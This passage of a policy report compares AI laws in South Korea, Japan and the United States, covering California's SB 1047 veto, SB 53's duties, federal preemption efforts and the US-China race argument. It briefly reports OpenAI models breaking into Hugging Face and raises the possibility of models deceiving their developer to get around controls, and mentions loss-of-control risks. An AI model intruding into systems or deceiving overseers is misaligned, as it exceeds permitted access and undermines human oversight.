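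It is harder to tell whether these duties were crowded out in Japan than in Korea. The outline came from a party working group and never became a bill, so it is an even weaker baseline than the British government's promised law. The Act shows that the government wanted to improve the "international competitiveness" of Japan's AI industry instead, but no published document explains why it abandoned the outline. Crowding out is therefore plausible but unproven. The Liberal Democratic Party has since changed its vocabulary as well, and a chapter of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes moving from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust".

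The Act does require a review that takes account of international trends, but it sets no date for one.

### Why Korea kept binding duties

The best-supported explanation is that supporters of regulation in Korea had votes in the legislature and an official body that could voice objections. The ministry needed civil groups and progressive lawmakers to accept its bill, and according to Park, its officials said informally that they could not get a legal basis for promotion without accepting regulation. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, opposition members sponsored twelve of the 19 merged bills, ruling-party members sponsored five, and the two sides sponsored two together. Japan has no national human rights commission that could have objected as Korea's did.

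Opposition strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Japan's ruling coalition lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it also needed other parties' votes, yet it passed a law without penalties. Both governments wanted to promote industry, so that doesn't explain the difference either. Timing may have helped Korea, because its parliament voted four weeks before President Trump returned to office, while Japan's cabinet submitted its bill two weeks after Vice-President Vance attacked strict AI regulation in Paris.

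Park also argues that the Korean ministry chose a law covering every industry partly to win authority over AI from rival ministries, much as it had earlier extended its powers from telecommunications to the internet. Japan gave AI to the whole cabinet, so no single regulator stood to gain from new duties. Park's evidence is partly his own observation, and he is a critic of the ministry's approach. But his account would explain why the ministry refused to suspend the Act and then enforced so little of it. Suspension would have taken away its new authority, and strict enforcement would have burdened the companies it was trying to help.

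## The United States: California's safety bills and the federal campaign against state laws

South Korea and Japan each put industrial promotion and safety into one national law. The United States has no equivalent, so the states have written most of its binding AI rules. The most important state for frontier AI is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and several of their proposals included no federal duties to replace the state ones.

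### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least 500 million dollars in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled.

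In August 2024 Wiener took industry advice and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to a legal bulletin by Bustamante. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. He noted that California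 had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he did not want to leave regulation to the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Newsom's objection to the threshold is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so it probably misses more small but dangerous models than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 did lighten the duties, which suggests that concern for the industry mattered more in the veto than the threshold did. Newsom's wish for evidence is more convincing, because he acted on it. After the veto he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report, published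 in June 2025, favoured building evidence through disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. SB 53 adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### What SB 53 kept

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor with SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The SB 53 column is based on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

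| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and follow one; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | Shrank |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | None | Went |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors | Went |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | No special liability for harm | Went |
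| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents without injury | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Shrank |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks | Shrank |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | 1 million dollars per violation | Shrank |

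The safety plan is now the core of the law. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, responds to incidents and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also follow the plan it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. But SB 53 sets no standard for the plan's content, and the committee called its approach "very light-touch". A company can comply by writing a weak plan and following it. It has some incentive to do so, because an ambitious plan gives the attorney general more to enforce.

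SB 53 has no equivalent of the shutdown duty, which developers could have met because it covered only the copies they controlled. An earlier version of SB 53 postponed outside audits to 2030, and lawmakers then removed them. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its own plan, hiding an incident or making false statements, but not for failing to take reasonable care. Victims can still sue for negligence under California's general law.

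SB 53 kept incident reporting but with a much narrower trigger. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident would probably be reportable only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

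SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that took a billion dollars of computing to train, SB 1047 allowed fines of 100 million dollars for a first violation and 300 million for later ones. SB 53's maximum fine equals 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company its main duties cover. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine does.

SB 53 goes further in one respect than the EU's AI Act, which generally exempts research and testing before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

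According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of motive. The committee's list of changes includes dropping the 2030 audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from whistleblower protection, and adding the limit on incidents. The opponents the committee names were business groups, such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, but Anthropic supported the bill.

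SB 1047 is a better baseline than most drafts, because both houses had passed it after Wiener's concessions. Against that baseline, its audits, shutdown duty and liability rule were probably crowded out, since the disclosure that SB 53 requires doesn't have a similar effect. The evidence of motive is strongest for the audits, which opponents of SB 53 had resisted directly, and weaker for the shutdown duty and the liability rule, which Wiener left out of the new bill after the veto. But California had no duties of this kind in force in 2024, so SB 53 still made state law stricter.

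### How Washington can remove a state duty

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can write a federal rule as a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more, or as a floor, which allows them to. It can also block state laws without writing any rule of its own. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report an accident and a federal law gives them 30. If the federal rule is a ceiling, every developer has 30 days, but if it is a floor, the state's 15-day deadline still applies. If Congress blocks the state law without requiring reports itself, nobody has to report at all.

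| Federal step | Effect on state duties | Federal duty in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | States may not enforce most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and a loss of some funding | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocks state laws on developing AI models for three years | Transparency for frontier developers; voluntary standards for labelling |
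| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A ceiling in three areas | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Proposed revision, November 2026 | A floor in the same areas | The same |

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. At the end of June, senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz cut it to five years and added exceptions for laws that protect children, artists and workers. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new text "fixes nothing". Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz, the main champion of preemption, also voted for removal once the compromise failed.

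President Trump joined the campaign against state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws. He is right that an order does not repeal them, but it can make them expensive for states to keep.

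Colorado gave up much of its law before any court had ruled. Its 2024 act required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were only part of the cause. Polis had worried about the act's effect on the industry when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it. This is still the clearest American case of crowding out, because Colorado had already enacted the law, though it was not yet in force, and replaced much of it with notices, which do not test a hiring program for bias.

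The federal government continued to attack the old Colorado law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides acts like Colorado's wherever they conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed the act.

States have had some success in court. Minnesota bans nudifier apps, as the EU now does, and xAI sued to block the state's ban. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that in September a federal judge refused to block the ban while the case continues, and found that the balance weighed "heavily in favor of the state". The decision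 is a poor guide to how courts would treat SB 53, because few judges would hesitate over sexual images of real people, while the harms SB 53 addresses have mostly not happened yet.

### What Congress would put in place of state laws

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, lead the effort to write a federal replacement. Their June 2026 draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have weakened a California law that makes companies with more than a million monthly users mark AI-generated images, video and audio. A federal agency would have developed voluntary standards in place of that binding requirement, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

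In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is a much better exchange. It would block new state duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and impose federal duties in all three areas. Federal law would require the audits that California gave up, though California could no longer go further. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

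The bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A supporter quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases asked for a clause keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, developers might temporarily have no duty under either. SB 53 addresses this problem by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The state must withdraw that acceptance if the rule weakens.

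*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September and that none had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set a minimum standard that states could exceed, instead of a maximum, and Democrats will control the House from January. With a minimum standard, somebody must decide which rule is more protective when, for example, a state sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer accidents. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that preempts state AI rules, so SB 53 remained in force.

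### The race with China

Supporters of preemption often complain that companies must follow a "patchwork" of different state laws. This is a reasonable argument for one national standard, but not for having no standard. The argument for fewer rules is that the United States is racing China, and that rules at home would let China take the lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this argument from the companies' March 2025 submissions on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state rules could hurt American competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks.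 Amazon linked national security to open markets.

Abiri also quotes a submission from Anthropic, which wanted to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But Anthropic's warning that developers might move abroad concerned energy supply, and the company asked for federal agencies able to assess powerful models quickly. The submission is therefore weak evidence that the whole industry used the race to oppose safety rules.

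Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it holds only if speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the lead brings more security than the rules would have.

#### Whether a lead lasts

On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over that period the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, openly released models and researchers changing employers. He also says American export controls on chips pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

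These figures probably understate the American lead. Users' everyday questions don't separate strong models well, and the gap on an easy test closes as both models approach full marks. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. A lead of a few months could also matter more than it used to, because AI now speeds up AI research, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and the leader may be able to build on its advantage. Abiri's evidence from 2024 and 2025 doesn't cover that possibility, but it does show that nobody can count on keeping a lead for years.

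#### How much rules slow developers

Abiri's main claim here is that well-designed rules can help innovation. Firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. The typical American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms set fixed timetables and gave the regulator more resources. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri concedes that rules can be costly, citing the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year.

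Most of these examples show that a good regulatory system works better than a bad one, not that it is faster than no system at all. The drug reviews became quicker, but companies still had to pass them. His point about China is stronger. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. Yet in January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's AI order by saying that China would "obviously not" restrain its own companies. China's assessments deal much more with political content than with catastrophic misuse, but they still delay releases.

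The race argument also blurs the difference between delaying a release and slowing research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If each new model must spend one month in testing before release, while research continues, customers see a lead of five months, and it stays at five. If a rule instead slows research itself by 10 per cent, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year:

6 ÷ 1.2 = 5 years until it is gone.

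Even this overstates the loss if Chinese developers partly learn from American models, since slower American progress would then slow them too. SB 53 should cause little delay of either kind, because it mostly requires documents that, according to the law's findings, the major developers already published voluntarily. The argument is stronger against SB 1047, which could have kept a finished model off the market.

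#### Whether the lead makes the country safer

Finally, Abiri considers three periods. In the near term, AI makes disinformation and hacking easier. Within a few years, it may help small groups build biological weapons. Later, developers may race to deploy systems that nobody can control. In each period, he argues, deregulation removes the tools that would limit the damage, while rivals soon acquire the same capabilities. Each country's attempt to get ahead therefore leaves both countries less safe, which is why his title echoes the Cold War term "mutually assured destruction."

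The part on disinformation is the least persuasive for this dispute, because it mainly calls for duties on online platforms, while SB 1047 and SB 53 deal with frontier developers. Foreign agents can also use models that American law doesn't reach. Fast diffusion also weakens his case on biological weapons. If a dangerous capability spreads from China within months, an American safeguard delays the threat only by those months, though laboratories and hospitals could use the time to prepare. His case is strongest on loss of control, because a developer's own unreleased model can cause that harm before any rival catches up, and domestic rules can reach that developer.

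Some safety duties also help protect the US lead over China in AI. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a model against theft before training it, and SB 53 requires them to explain how they protect unreleased weights. A rival that steals a model saves the cost of training it, so a moratorium that blocked such duties could have helped China catch up.
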